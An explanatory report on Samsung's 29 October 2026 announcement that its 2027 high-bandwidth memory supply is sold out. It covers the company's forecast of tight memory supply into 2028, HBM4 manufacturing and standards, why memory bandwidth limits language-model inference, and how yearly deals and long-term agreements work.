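# Samsung's sold-out high-bandwidth memory for 2027 and its forecast of a shortage into 2028

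## What Samsung said on 29 October 2026

On 29 October 2026, in a call with investors about its third-quarter results, Samsung Electronics said it had already sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it will supply in 2027. HBM is stacked memory that sits beside the processor in nearly all leading AI hardware, and Samsung is one of three companies that make nearly all of it. Samsung also forecast that AI-driven demand would exceed the industry's supply of memory by more in 2027 than in 2026. It expected supply to stay tight in 2028, citing the combined view of market research firms.

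Soon-Cheol Park, the chief financial officer, gave the outlook for the whole company, and Jaejune Kim, the executive vice president in charge of memory sales, spoke for the memory business. According to 东方财富网's *三星电子财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the prepared remarks, Daniel Oh, the head of investor relations, warned at the start that the call might include forward-looking statements and that actual results could differ. Companies give this kind of warning on every earnings call, but it is relevant here because two of the three claims are forecasts from a seller whose customers will pay more if they believe them.

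### The chips in question

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data a computer's processor is working on. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash memory keeps its contents without power but works more slowly, and computers, phones and data centres use it for storage, often in solid-state drives (SSDs). Samsung sells both through one memory business, so "memory" in its statements can mean DRAM, NAND or both.

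HBM is a kind of DRAM in which several DRAM chips are stacked on a logic chip called the base die. The stack sits right beside a processor and exchanges data with it over thousands of short connections. The processor is usually an AI accelerator, which trains or runs AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Conventional DRAM is all other DRAM, the ordinary chips and modules used in servers, PCs and phones.

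Factories make all these chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips and are then cut apart. Memory makers measure factory capacity in wafers per month. A wafer used for HBM cannot be used for conventional DRAM, so a decision about memory for AI accelerators can affect the price of a laptop.

In practice, a buyer whom Samsung turns away can ask only the other two large producers of HBM, SK Hynix, also South Korean, and the American company Micron.

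### The quarter behind the claims

Samsung's revenue for July to September was 195.3 trillion won and its operating profit was 107.4 trillion won, both records for the fourth quarter in a row. *Samsung earns record-breaking profit of $80.5 billion, thanks to memory chips* (Shaik, 2026) converts these figures to $146.3 billion and $80.5 billion. Operating profit was almost nine times that of a year earlier, which 凤凰网's *三星2026年Q3财报* (2026) gives as 12.17 trillion won.

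The semiconductor division earned 106.5 trillion won of Samsung's 107.4 trillion won profit. It makes memory, designs processors and sensors, and runs a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of the division's 147.1 trillion won in revenue, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]* (권, 2026), a report of the call for the Korean news site iNews24. Samsung does not publish separate profits for the design and foundry businesses, but securities analysts estimate that both still lost money. If they did, memory alone earned more than 106.5 trillion won.

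The division that makes phones, televisions and appliances lost 0.8 trillion won, after a profit of 3.5 trillion in the same quarter of 2025. Baburajan K (2026), in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*, lists the rising price of memory among the pressures on the phone business. Samsung's phones need the same scarce parts as everyone else's, so higher memory prices raise its costs as a device maker, but at these prices it gains much more from selling memory than it loses on devices.

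Judging by Kim's remarks, most of the growth came from higher prices rather than from selling more chips. Samsung's average selling price rose 20% for DRAM and nearly 10% for NAND from the second quarter to the third, while shipments of each grew only by a low to middle single-digit percentage. The 20% is an average over all the DRAM that Samsung sold, so it doesn't show how the price of HBM changed.

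A weaker dollar and other currency movements reduced operating profit by about 10 trillion won compared with the second quarter. The operating margin still rose from 52% to 55%.

Kim expected fourth-quarter shipments to grow 15% to 20% for DRAM and about 15% for NAND. He said demand was growing faster than production, despite Samsung's efforts to make more. The company is also investing in future capacity. Oh put capital expenditure for 2026 at 84.4 trillion won, 31.7 trillion more than in 2025, with 76.8 trillion going to semiconductors. The semiconductor figure also covers the foundry business, including its new factory in Taylor, Texas, so not all of it is for memory.

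Park expected the semiconductor division to do even better in 2027. Samsung's share price fell, however, because investors were unsure how long the boom would last (The Irish Times, *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening*, 2026).

### The wording of the three claims

The statement about HBM is the most definite of the three. As 권 quotes it, Samsung said that it had completed negotiations over its 2027 HBM supply at target prices that reflected how competitive its products are, and that the supply was "already sold out". Samsung added that major customers kept asking for more. Samsung was describing its own order book rather than making a forecast, but nobody outside the company and its customers can inspect that order book, so the claim rests on Samsung's word. What the sale commits each side to depends on the contracts.

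The Korean phrase for what Samsung had sold means "supply volume", but 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能全售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应紧张* (2026) translated it as production capacity. Capacity is what the factories could make. Supply volume is what Samsung plans to deliver, which depends partly on how it divides its wafers between HBM and conventional DRAM. Samsung has therefore found a buyer for every HBM stack in its 2027 plan, but this does not show that it couldn't make more. It may well have little room to change the plan, since it also said on the call that it had little spare supply for memory customers who wanted to enlarge their long-term contracts.

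Kim, the memory executive present, probably said the sentence, but the Korean reports credit it only to Samsung. Neither he nor Park said it in his prepared remarks, so it very probably came in the question period that followed.

The wording of the forecast for 2027 varies by source. Baburajan K, paraphrasing Samsung's written results, writes that growth in AI-related memory demand will exceed the industry's supply "by a wider margin than in 2026". In the Chinese transcript, Park said only that strong investment in AI would raise demand for memory far above supply. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) seems to combine the two statements, forecasting that demand will "far exceed the industry supply compared to 2026".

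These versions are not equivalent, because demand could be far above supply in both years even if the gap between them shrank. Only the comparison with 2026 means that Samsung forecast a growing gap, and there are good grounds for preferring it. The Chinese transcript is rough. Its sentence about memory names the consumer division, where only the semiconductor division makes sense, so a single adverb in it is weak evidence. The comparative version is oddly worded, since taken literally it compares a rate of growth with a quantity. The natural reading is that demand will grow faster than supply and so widen the existing gap. None of the three versions specifies how wide the gap is now or will be.

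The forecast is also limited to demand from AI. Kim expected demand from phones and PCs to undergo some adjustment in 2027, meaning that it would weaken. He expected the growth to come from the large data-centre companies and from leading AI developers that are building their own data centres. The 2027 forecast is Samsung's own.

권 (2026) gives the fullest quotation, in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*. Samsung first gave its own view that unprecedentedly strong memory demand would continue through 2027, as companies raced to build AI infrastructure and personal AI agents spread. For 2028, it relied instead on the combined opinions of various market research firms, which the quotation does not name, and said "this tight supply situation" could be expected to continue that year as well.

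Samsung took the forecast of a tight 2028 from research firms, but it argued in its own voice that supply would be slow to respond, because new factories take a long time to build and the coming generations of HBM use more silicon. Much of the coverage dropped this distinction. For instance, *[컨콜] 삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 부족 2028년까지"* (이, 2026) has Samsung itself forecasting a shortage that lasts until 2028. That attribution is understandable, because Kim had forecast much the same in July, and *Samsung* (Chen, 2026) mentions no research firms in its account of that call.

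Samsung's forecast for 2028 is also weaker in content than its forecast for 2027. It expects the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027, but for 2028 it expects only that supply will stay tight, which could be true even if the gap had begun to close. Samsung did not say when conditions might ease, either in 2028 or later.

### Two common slips

Some accounts date the news to 30 October. Readers might take that date from, for example, HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyédévében* (2026), which appeared that day. The call took place in Seoul on the morning of Thursday 29 October, and 이's report of it is timed at 11:05 that morning. Time zones don't explain the later date, because Seoul is ahead of Europe and America. In New York, the call fell on the evening of the 28th.

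The other slip changes the meaning of the announcement. HardverFokusz.hu reported that Samsung's 2027 stock of HBM4 had sold out, but Samsung's statement covered all the HBM it will supply that year. HBM4 is the generation that memory makers are ramping up in 2026, and it appears in most of the headlines. Samsung's HBM4 sales more than tripled in the third quarter from the quarter before, but still made up only about 60% of its HBM revenue. The mix will change again in 2027, because Samsung plans to start mass production of the next version, HBM4E, in the first half of the year and raise its output in the second.

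The names HBM4 and HBM4E are easy to confuse, even in careful reporting. *[컨콜] 삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판..10개사와 메모리 LTA 협상"(종합)* (박 and 박, 2026) correctly applies the sold-out claim to HBM as a whole, but then says that Samsung will begin mass production of HBM4 in the first half of 2027. Samsung was already selling HBM4 in quantity by then, and the start date belongs to HBM4E.

Samsung's statement means that a company buying memory for AI accelerators without a 2027 allocation cannot design for an older generation of Samsung's HBM or wait some months for its HBM4E, at least within the volumes Samsung now plans for that year. Either might have been possible if Samsung had sold out of HBM4 alone.

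## HBM4 and why AI accelerators depend on it

An HBM4 stack is a block of silicon a little over a centimetre across and less than a millimetre high. It holds up to sixteen DRAM dies (bare chips) on top of a base die, with thousands of copper wires running vertically through the silicon. HBM costs more per gigabyte than conventional DRAM and is harder to make. Makers of AI accelerators buy it because a language model has to read a huge amount of memory for every word it writes, and conventional DRAM can't supply the data fast enough.

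### How a stack is made

Besides forming the usual DRAM circuits, the manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into the wafer and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) are the vertical wires of the stack. SK Hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 of them, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report of a conference talk by the company. In the talk, SK Hynix listed uneven processing and copper contamination among the risks of this stage. Copper also expands more than silicon when heated, so the vias strain the material around them. Do, Wee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages* that the strain can crack the surrounding layers or push the ends of the copper above the surface, which spoils later joints.

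The maker then adds microbumps, which are tiny copper and solder contacts, and thins the wafer. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes these steps for a research stack modelled on HBM. The researchers formed bumps 20 micrometres wide, spaced 40 micrometres centre to centre, fixed the wafer to a temporary carrier, ground it down to 50 micrometres and plated copper pads on the thinned side.

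The dies have to be ground thin because the finished stack must fit a fixed height. For HBM4, the market research firm TrendForce reports a height of 775 micrometres, with either twelve or sixteen memory layers. If the memory dies and the base die share that height equally, each layer gets about 60 micrometres with twelve memory dies or 46 with sixteen, including the gaps. Dies this thin bend easily. When SK Hynix went from eight to twelve layers in HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, it had to make the dies 40% thinner, and it said warping became a significant problem. TrendForce adds that excessive thinning can degrade a die's performance and make it more vulnerable to shock.

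After cutting the memory wafer into dies, the maker stacks them on the base die and bonds them. Samsung and Micron have put a film between the dies and applied heat and pressure. TrendForce contrasts this with SK Hynix's method, which melts the bumps of the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with liquid resin. Either method can leave unfilled pockets between the bumps. These weaken the joints and hold in heat, which already has a long way to travel from the middle of the stack. SK Hynix says its resin carries heat away better than film does. ServeTheHome reported the opposite, but its reporter was typing during the talk, and SK Hynix is the better authority on its own process.

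Each extra layer adds another chance of failure. As an illustration, if each layer had a 99% chance of bonding correctly and one bad layer ruined the stack, about 89% of twelve-layer stacks and 85% of sixteen-layer stacks would work. SK Hynix therefore tests completed stacks before they go into a larger package.

Finally, the stack is mounted next to the processor on an interposer, a shared carrier, usually made of silicon, with much finer wiring than a circuit board. The short distance saves power but exposes the memory to the processor's heat. Silicon interposers are brittle and expand at a different rate from the plastic-based board beneath them, so the package can warp as it heats and cools. Memory used to be added near the end of assembly, but in AI packages it now goes in early and has to withstand the steps that follow. A fault at this point can waste an expensive processor as well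 as the memory.

### The HBM4 standard

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 standard, JESD270-4, in April 2025. The table compares HBM4 with typical HBM3E products. The HBM3E speeds and capacities come from a Siemens guide for chip designers (2026), the width and die size from Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), and the heights from the trade newspaper DIGITIMES.

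| | HBM3E, typical products | HBM4, JEDEC standard |
|---|---|---|
| Data connections per stack | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Speed per connection | 9.2 to 9.8 gigabits per second | up to 8 gigabits per second |
| Bandwidth per stack | about 1.2 terabytes per second | about 2 terabytes per second |
| DRAM layers | 8 or 12 | 4, 8, 12 or 16 |
| Capacity per die | 24 gigabits | 24 or 32 gigabits |
| Capacity per stack | 24 or 36 gigabytes | up to 64 gigabytes |
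| Height | 720 micrometres | 775 micrometres |

Bandwidth, the amount of data a stack can deliver per second, is the number of connections times the speed of each. Standard HBM4 has 2,048 connections at 8 gigabits per second each, for a total of 16,384 gigabits per second. A byte has eight bits, so that is 2,048 gigabytes per second, which agrees with the 2 terabytes per second in the standard. Each connection is slower than in HBM3E, so the whole gain comes from having twice as many. The wider interface also packs connections more densely, so their signals interfere with each other more easily.

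A stack's capacity is the number of dies multiplied by the capacity of each. A 24-gigabit die holds 3 gigabytes, so eight of them make a 24-gigabyte stack, twelve make 36 and sixteen make 48. The HBM4 standard's maximum of 64 gigabytes requires sixteen 32-gigabit dies. A twelve-layer HBM4 stack of 24-gigabit dies stores as much as a twelve-layer HBM3E stack, so at that height the buyer gains speed but not capacity.

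JEDEC designed HBM4 so that one memory controller, the circuit in the processor that manages the memory, can work with both HBM3 and HBM4. That makes it easier to design a processor for either, but the stacks are not interchangeable in a finished package, because an interposer built for HBM3 has wires for 1,024 connections per stack and HBM4 needs 2,048.

### Why bandwidth limits a language model's speed

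A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the accelerator's arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a phase called decoding. For each new token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It also has to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier text so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The accelerator does so little arithmetic on each number it reads that its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

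This puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. An accelerator with eight twelve-layer HBM4 stacks would hold 288 gigabytes and, at the standard's speed, deliver 16,384 gigabytes per second. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that Meta's Llama 3 model of this size needs another 1.3 gigabytes to store the context for a text of about 4,000 tokens. Generating each new token requires reading both the weights and the context, or 141.3 gigabytes, so the accelerator could generate at most 116 tokens per second (16,384 ÷ 141.3). Extra arithmetic units would not raise that limit. For Nvidia's B200, whose older memory delivers 8 terabytes per second, Patel and Singh put the limit at 57 tokens per second, counting the weights alone.

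A service with many users can produce far more tokens in total through batching, in which the accelerator reads the weights once and uses them to produce one token for each user. It must still read each user's stored context separately, because each one is different. The next table continues the example.

| Users served at once | Context per user | Data read per step | Ceiling per user | Ceiling for all users |
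|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4,000 tokens | 141 GB | 116 tokens/s | 116 tokens/s |
| 64 | about 4,000 tokens | 223 GB | 73 tokens/s | about 4,700 tokens/s |
| 1 | about 131,000 tokens | 183 GB | 90 tokens/s | 90 tokens/s |
| 3 | about 131,000 tokens | 269 GB | 61 tokens/s | 183 tokens/s |

With short texts, 64 users together get about forty times the output of one, and each still gets nearly two-thirds of the speed a single user would. With long texts, each context takes 42.9 gigabytes, so a fourth user would not fit into the 288 gigabytes of memory. Capacity then limits the service as much as bandwidth does. *FlashAccel* (2026) describes a similar case on older hardware, where a model of 32 billion weights leaves room on an 80-gigabyte accelerator for only eight users at 8,000 tokens each.

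The stored context can even make up most of the data the accelerator reads. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights processing long texts, *HiKV* (2026) found that the context's share of memory traffic rose from about 20% with one user to more than 90% with 64. Large batches also make each user wait longer for the next token, and *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) identifies this delay as a limit on batch size.

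Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only some of the weights for each token. Mixtral, for instance, uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion. Generating a token for a single user then requires reading much less data, but all the weights must still be in memory, and a large batch will use most of them anyway. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen is a more general remedy. It cuts the weights in the earlier example to 35 gigabytes and raises the single-user ceiling almost fourfold, usually with a small loss of accuracy. An operator short of HBM can benefit a lot from such software techniques.

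Real systems run below the ceiling. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Josef Chen (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights as they served a single user. In the main test, Nvidia's L4 reached 81% of its ceiling, but the H100, with memory eleven times as fast, reached only 27%. Chen attributes the H100's gap to the time the host computer spends launching thousands of small operations. Removing that overhead made the H100 1.26 times as fast, but that is still only about a third of its ceiling, so launch time can't be the whole explanation. Small models on fast chips are probably an unfavourable case, because each step takes only a few milliseconds and any fixed delay takes up a larger share of the total. Still, doubling the bandwidth will not double the speed unless software delays also shrink.

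Other kinds of memory are poor substitutes for HBM. A module of DDR5, the usual server memory, delivers about 51 gigabytes per second, so matching one standard HBM4 stack would take forty modules. SRAM, the memory built into processors, is much faster than HBM but takes up a lot of space. The accelerator company Groq gets about 80 terabytes per second from SRAM but fits only hundreds of megabytes on each chip, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, point out that both Groq and Cerebras, another company that relied on SRAM, later had to add external DRAM. They propose stacking flash memory the same way as HBM, for about ten times the capacity. But flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could hold a model's weights but not a context that changes with every token.

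### Samsung's HBM4 and its rivals

Samsung (2026) announced on 12 February that it had begun mass production of HBM4 at 11.7 gigabits per second per connection, 46% above the standard, with a maximum of 13. It advertises a bandwidth of up to 3.3 terabytes per second per stack, which requires the maximum speed (2,048 connections × 13 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 3,328 gigabytes per second). At 11.7 gigabits, a stack delivers 3.0 terabytes per second. Samsung's claim of a 2.7-fold improvement over HBM3E also uses HBM4's maximum speed, compared with HBM3E at 9.6 gigabits. At 11.7 gigabits, the improvement is 2.4-fold.

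The announcement lists capacities of 24 to 36 gigabytes for twelve-layer stacking and 48 gigabytes for a later sixteen-layer version. The 24-gigabyte product very probably has eight layers, because twelve would require 16-gigabit dies, which the standard does not include.

Samsung makes the memory dies in its 1c process, the sixth generation of 10-nanometre-class DRAM. SK Hynix chose the older 1b process for its HBM4 to focus on stability, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics begins HBM4 shipping for 1st time* (2026). Samsung says the newer process gives it room for higher speeds. A newer process is also riskier because its maker has had less time to fix faults, and Samsung took that risk after yield problems with its HBM3E.

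Samsung makes the base die on its own foundry's 4-nanometre process. The base die handles the signals between the memory and the processor, and a process meant for logic chips gives it faster and more efficient transistors than a DRAM process would. Samsung says its HBM4 is 40% more power-efficient than its HBM3E and dissipates heat 30% better, though it also credits these gains to changes in the stack's wiring and power supply. SK Hynix also uses a foundry process for its base die. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC has prepared HBM4 base dies in 12- and 5-nanometre versions, according to Zuhair's *JEDEC Relaxes HBM4 Memory Thickness on Request of Major Manufacturers*.

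Samsung owns both the memory factories and the foundry, so it can design the two kinds of die together and doesn't have to wait for another company's production slots. But its HBM4 then competes with its foundry customers for capacity. The base die needs a foundry process of 8 nanometres or below, and Samsung said on the October call that it expected demand for those processes to exceed capacity, as 권 reports.

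### What HBM4E and HBM5 change

HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, has no common JEDEC standard yet, so the details vary by maker. The components supplier Ersa Electronics lists speeds of 14 to 16 gigabits per second per connection and total bandwidths of 3.6 to 4.0 terabytes per second, which is consistent with 2,048 connections. SK Hynix has previewed a twelve-layer version with 48 gigabytes, according to a headline in Wccftech's *JEDEC Moving Towards HBM4 Spec Finalization*. That is 32 gigabits per die, so HBM4E could offer a third more capacity than today's twelve-layer HBM4 without a taller stack.

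Makers also want to stack more layers. HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, may have up to twenty memory layers, which would be very hard to fit into 775 micrometres with microbumps. One solution is hybrid bonding, which needs no bumps or filling between dies. The maker polishes two surfaces of copper and glass-like insulator until they are almost perfectly flat, cleans them and presses them together at room temperature. The insulator sticks at once, and heating to more than 200°C then fuses the copper.

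Hybrid bonding tolerates very little error. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a particle a few nanometres across can leave a void. A curved die also causes problems, either stretching out of alignment or trapping air, depending on which way it curves. Bonding whole wafers together is quick and accurate, but it can join a good die to a defective one. Placing tested dies one by one avoids that but takes longer.

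The other solution is to allow a taller stack. JEDEC did this for HBM4 by raising the limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, which made hybrid bonding less urgent. It was considering a limit of about 900 micrometres from HBM4E onwards, according to TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026). According to an earlier TrendForce report, the industry expected a gradual switch to hybrid bonding from late 2026 or 2027. If JEDEC raises the limit again, makers can delay the switch and keep using their existing equipment.

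Samsung's warning that the coming generations use more silicon refers to HBM4E and HBM5, whose larger dies also need more metal wiring. HBM4E is probably more important than HBM5 for supply in 2028. Samsung aims to start mass production of 1d, the DRAM process it intends for HBM5, only in late 2027, according to a headline in Wccftech's *Samsung Begins HBM4 Memory Mass Production*, and SK Hynix's roadmap places HBM5 between 2029 and 2031. Samsung may be earlier than SK Hynix, but a product that has just entered production can use only a small share of the industry's wafers in 2028.

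## What "sold out" means

Samsung had not yet made most of its 2027 HBM when it called the supply "sold out" in October 2026. The phrase means that Samsung and its customers have settled volumes and prices in their yearly talks. HBM makers negotiate prices a year ahead because they need time to prepare the lines that stack and package the chips, according to Seok (2026), a reporter for the South Korean news site Digital Today. Conventional DRAM prices are negotiated every quarter.

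In April 2026, Samsung said customers who feared shortages were already placing orders for 2027, which was earlier than they had ordered in the past. Samsung has not revealed its target prices or the volume, and it has not promised to meet customers' requests for more.

### Capacity, plans, contracts and deliveries

A maker can plan to produce less HBM than its factories could make, because it also needs wafers for conventional DRAM. Contracted volume is the part of this planned output that customers have agreed to buy. Deliveries are the working stacks that reach customers, who accept them in volume only after testing the product themselves, a step called qualification. In a sold-out year, contracted volume equals planned output, but the maker may still deliver more or less than planned.

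In an invented example, a maker has the equipment to start 15 million stacks a year. It plans to start 12.5 million, expects 80% of them to work, and sells the resulting 10 million in advance. If it started all 15 million and 80% worked, it could deliver 12 million.

| What happens | Stacks started | Share that work | Working stacks | Delivered in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 12.5 million | 80% | 10 million | 10 million |
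| More stacks fail than expected | 12.5 million | 72% | 9 million | 9 million |
| A customer for 2 million stacks qualifies the product three months late | 12.5 million | 80% | 10 million | 9.5 million |
| The maker takes wafers from conventional DRAM | 13.75 million | 80% | 11 million | 11 million |

In every row, the maker could truthfully have announced in advance that the year was sold out. In the third row, half a million good stacks stay in a warehouse unless another customer has qualified the same product and wants them.

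Samsung described its 2026 plan in bits, meaning total storage capacity, and probably plans 2027 the same way. A plan for 360 million gigabytes could be met with 10 million twelve-layer stacks of 36 gigabytes or 7.5 million sixteen-layer stacks of 48 gigabytes. An accelerator is designed for a fixed number of stacks, so the number of accelerators that the sold-out memory can equip depends on which stacks Samsung makes.

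### The same claim a year earlier

Samsung said something similar about 2026 on 30 October 2025. The headline of The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics* called its 2026 HBM "virtually sold out", but in the article Samsung says only that it had secured customer demand for its planned production. In Stock Alarm's transcript of the call, *Q3 2025 Earnings Conference Call*, the English interpreter starts to say that Samsung had secured "customer demand" for the planned volumes, then changes this to the weaker "significant customer demand", which could cover only part of those volumes.

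In 2025, Samsung described the plan as a significant increase on that year but gave no figure. It said it was considering further expansion because customers kept asking for more. It did not say that it had settled prices, so its statement about 2027, which covers both price and volume, is more definite.

Events in 2026 were broadly in line with the claim. In April, Samsung said it had sold all the HBM capacity it had prepared and expected full-year HBM sales to more than triple. The brokerage KB Securities had forecast in December 2025 that Samsung's HBM shipments would roughly triple, rising 203%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' Q4 Semiconductor Profit to Surge Fivefold*. If both forecasts prove right, most of the growth in 2026 will have come from volume rather than price.

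The growth was uneven, however. Rupani (2026), in *Samsung postQ snapshot*, counted HBM among the weak spots of Samsung's first quarter, even though customers had already reserved the year's supply. In July, as 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급 부족 2028년까지"…5대 빅테크와 5년 계약[컨콜종합]*, reported, Samsung forecast that HBM4 revenue would more than triple in the third quarter, which it did.

A sold-out year doesn't guarantee that the newest product will arrive on schedule, so the mix of products may still fall short of the plan. In April, Samsung expected HBM4 to bring in more than half of its 2026 HBM sales. On 1 October, 이데일리's *삼성전자, 내년 HBM 가격 2배 뛴다…D램 공급 부족 장기화* (2026) reported a forecast of 40%. If that is right, customers received proportionally more of the older HBM3E than Samsung had expected.

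Samsung never put a number on its 2026 plan, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of it the company delivered. There is no sign that Samsung cut the total or that customers cancelled. But demand kept rising in 2026, and Samsung would have quickly replaced any customer who dropped out, so the year provides little evidence of how such commitments would hold up if demand fell.

### Prices and margins

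Setting HBM prices for the whole year put Samsung at a disadvantage in 2026. If conventional DRAM prices rise by 20% a quarter, they are 73% higher in the fourth quarter than in the first (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73), while an HBM price agreed for the year stays the same. Samsung acknowledged in April that rapid price rises had made conventional DRAM more profitable than HBM. This suggests that HBM prices for 2026 largely held, since Samsung had a strong reason to raise them.

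As early as its October 2025 call, Samsung said it would compare the profitability of HBM and conventional DRAM before adding any HBM beyond its 2026 plan. The same comparison will affect whether customers get the extra HBM they want in 2027. In April, Samsung expected the difference in profitability to narrow sharply in 2027 because the shortage strengthened its position in the HBM talks, but it did not say the difference would disappear. If conventional DRAM still earns more per wafer, Samsung has little financial reason to exceed its HBM plan, even though customers would buy the extra stacks.

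Samsung's "target" prices may be much higher than 2026 prices. KB expects Samsung's average HBM price to rise by 100% to 150% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (2026). The article links the increase to a shift toward higher-value products, with HBM4 growing from 40% to 80% of HBM revenue.

The shift toward HBM4 cannot explain most of that increase. Suppose all the other HBM is HBM3E, neither product's price changes, and HBM4 costs twice as much per gigabyte. If HBM4's share of revenue rose from 40% to 80%, the average price would rise by only a third. HBM4 would have to cost six times as much as HBM3E for the shift alone to double the average. KB must therefore expect buyers to pay considerably more for the same product, unless its figures include a large amount of more expensive HBM4E.

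### Long-term agreements

Samsung also sells memory under long-term agreements (LTAs), which cover several years. By the October 2026 call it had signed them with ten large customers, up from five in July, and was negotiating with ten more, some of whom were close to signing. The first customers were large data-centre operators, but phone, car and network-equipment makers now want these agreements too. Some existing customers have asked for longer terms.

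| | Yearly HBM deal | Long-term agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Products | HBM | DRAM and NAND; how far HBM is included is unclear |
| Length | One year | Five years, with yearly extensions |
| Price | Agreed in advance for the year | Minimum price for conventional products; other terms secret |
| Security for Samsung | Not disclosed | Prepayments that work like deposits |
| Position in October 2026 | All planned 2027 supply sold | Ten customers signed, ten in talks |

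The standard contract term is five years, and the parties can add another year each year, so a customer who keeps extending always has several years of supply ahead. Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics*, an analyst note from July, estimated an average term of three years. That average probably includes older contracts, because according to The Asia Business Daily, KB said in August that large data-centre companies had begun asking for five years instead of the traditional three.

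For conventional products, Samsung has set a minimum price, which it says is high enough to offset the risk of investing in new factories. It has not revealed the level, and *Samsung earnings call*, a newsletter by the investor aaig, points out that the minimum could still be low. Samsung has publicly described only this lower limit, but Morningstar writes that the industry's long-term agreements include price bands, which limit increases as well as falls. Morningstar believes these bands were already slowing the rise in Samsung's DRAM prices by mid-2026.

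Customers also pay part of the money in advance, and by July they had paid about a quarter of the prepayments due. The total is confidential. The quarter figure comes from a Samsung quotation in 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "글로벌 5대 고객과 LTA…메모리 60~70% 장기계약*, and Jaejune Kim's words in Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Finalizes Long-Term Contracts with Five Big Tech Companies* (2026) agree with it. 권's summary of the July call instead gives the prepayments as about 25% of the contracted volume, which doesn't match either source's quoted words.

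The prepayments are large enough to affect Samsung's payments to shareholders. The company has promised shareholders half of its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, for 2024 to 2026. Samsung's *Matters related to public disclosure obligation* (2026), an August notice to investors, excludes the LTA prepayments from that calculation because they are "in the nature of deposits".

Samsung aims to put 60% to 70% of its 2030 production capacity under LTAs. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*, quotes Samsung giving this target on the October call, and 박 and 박 also give 2030 as the date. Some reports present the target as a share of current output. According to Money Today's headline, Samsung has already secured "at least 70%", but in the same article Kim calls 60% to 70% of "planned capacity" achievable.

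The amount of capacity covered by the 65% target depends heavily on which year's capacity is used. If Samsung's capacity grew by half between now and 2030, 65% of the 2030 figure would equal 97.5% of today's capacity. A buyer therefore can't use the target to work out how much of Samsung's 2027 output is still available. Kim said in July that Samsung was leaving the rest of its capacity outside the agreements to keep its supply flexible.

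It is also unclear how LTAs relate to yearly HBM deals. KB counts them separately, while Samsung refers to LTAs for DRAM as a whole, which includes HBM, and says the terms vary by product. A customer might reserve HBM for five years and still negotiate its price annually. Either way, the LTAs do not show that Samsung has sold its HBM for 2028, because it has announced completed price talks only for 2027.

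### How much of Samsung's memory is booked

On 20 October, nine days before Samsung's announcement, KB estimated that customers had already booked 80% of the company's planned 2027 memory output (이데일리, *삼성전자 19% 급락했지만…"내년 이익 성장 이미 확보*, 2026). EconoTimes reported KB's breakdown, in which five-year agreements cover 70% of Samsung's planned conventional DRAM and NAND, and separate commitments cover all of its HBM.

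If HBM is a share *h* of KB's total, these parts give 0.7 × (1 − *h*) + *h* = 0.8, so *h* is one third. Even if KB rounded up from 75%, HBM would have to be a sixth of the total. Its share of storage capacity must be far smaller. Samsung plans to launch a 256-terabyte SSD in early 2027, and one of those drives holds as much data as 7,000 HBM stacks of 36 gigabytes. KB's 80% is therefore probably a share of sales value, so it doesn't show that only a fifth of Samsung's chips remain for other buyers.

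Samsung has since confirmed the HBM part of the estimate. The 70% figure for conventional memory is more doubtful, because it equals the top of Samsung's target range for 2030. KB may know more about the contracts than Samsung has published, or it may have applied the 2030 target to 2027. Nine days later, Samsung still described 60% to 70% as a goal it was getting closer to.

KB's language has also varied. In March, *Samsung to Reach 320,000 Won* (Financial News, 2026) covered a KB note recommending Samsung's shares, and its headline described memory as "fully sold out through next year", which would include all of 2027. If that had been literally true, KB could not have found 20% unsold in October. "Sold out" there probably meant only that buyers wanted more than Samsung could make.

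In late November, Shaik (2026) wrote in *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* that Samsung had reportedly found buyers for most of its capacity through 2029, though the headline omits "most". The claim is plausible, because a five-year contract signed in 2026 lasts beyond 2029 and Samsung's target is more than half of capacity. For the same reason, it adds little to what Samsung had already said.

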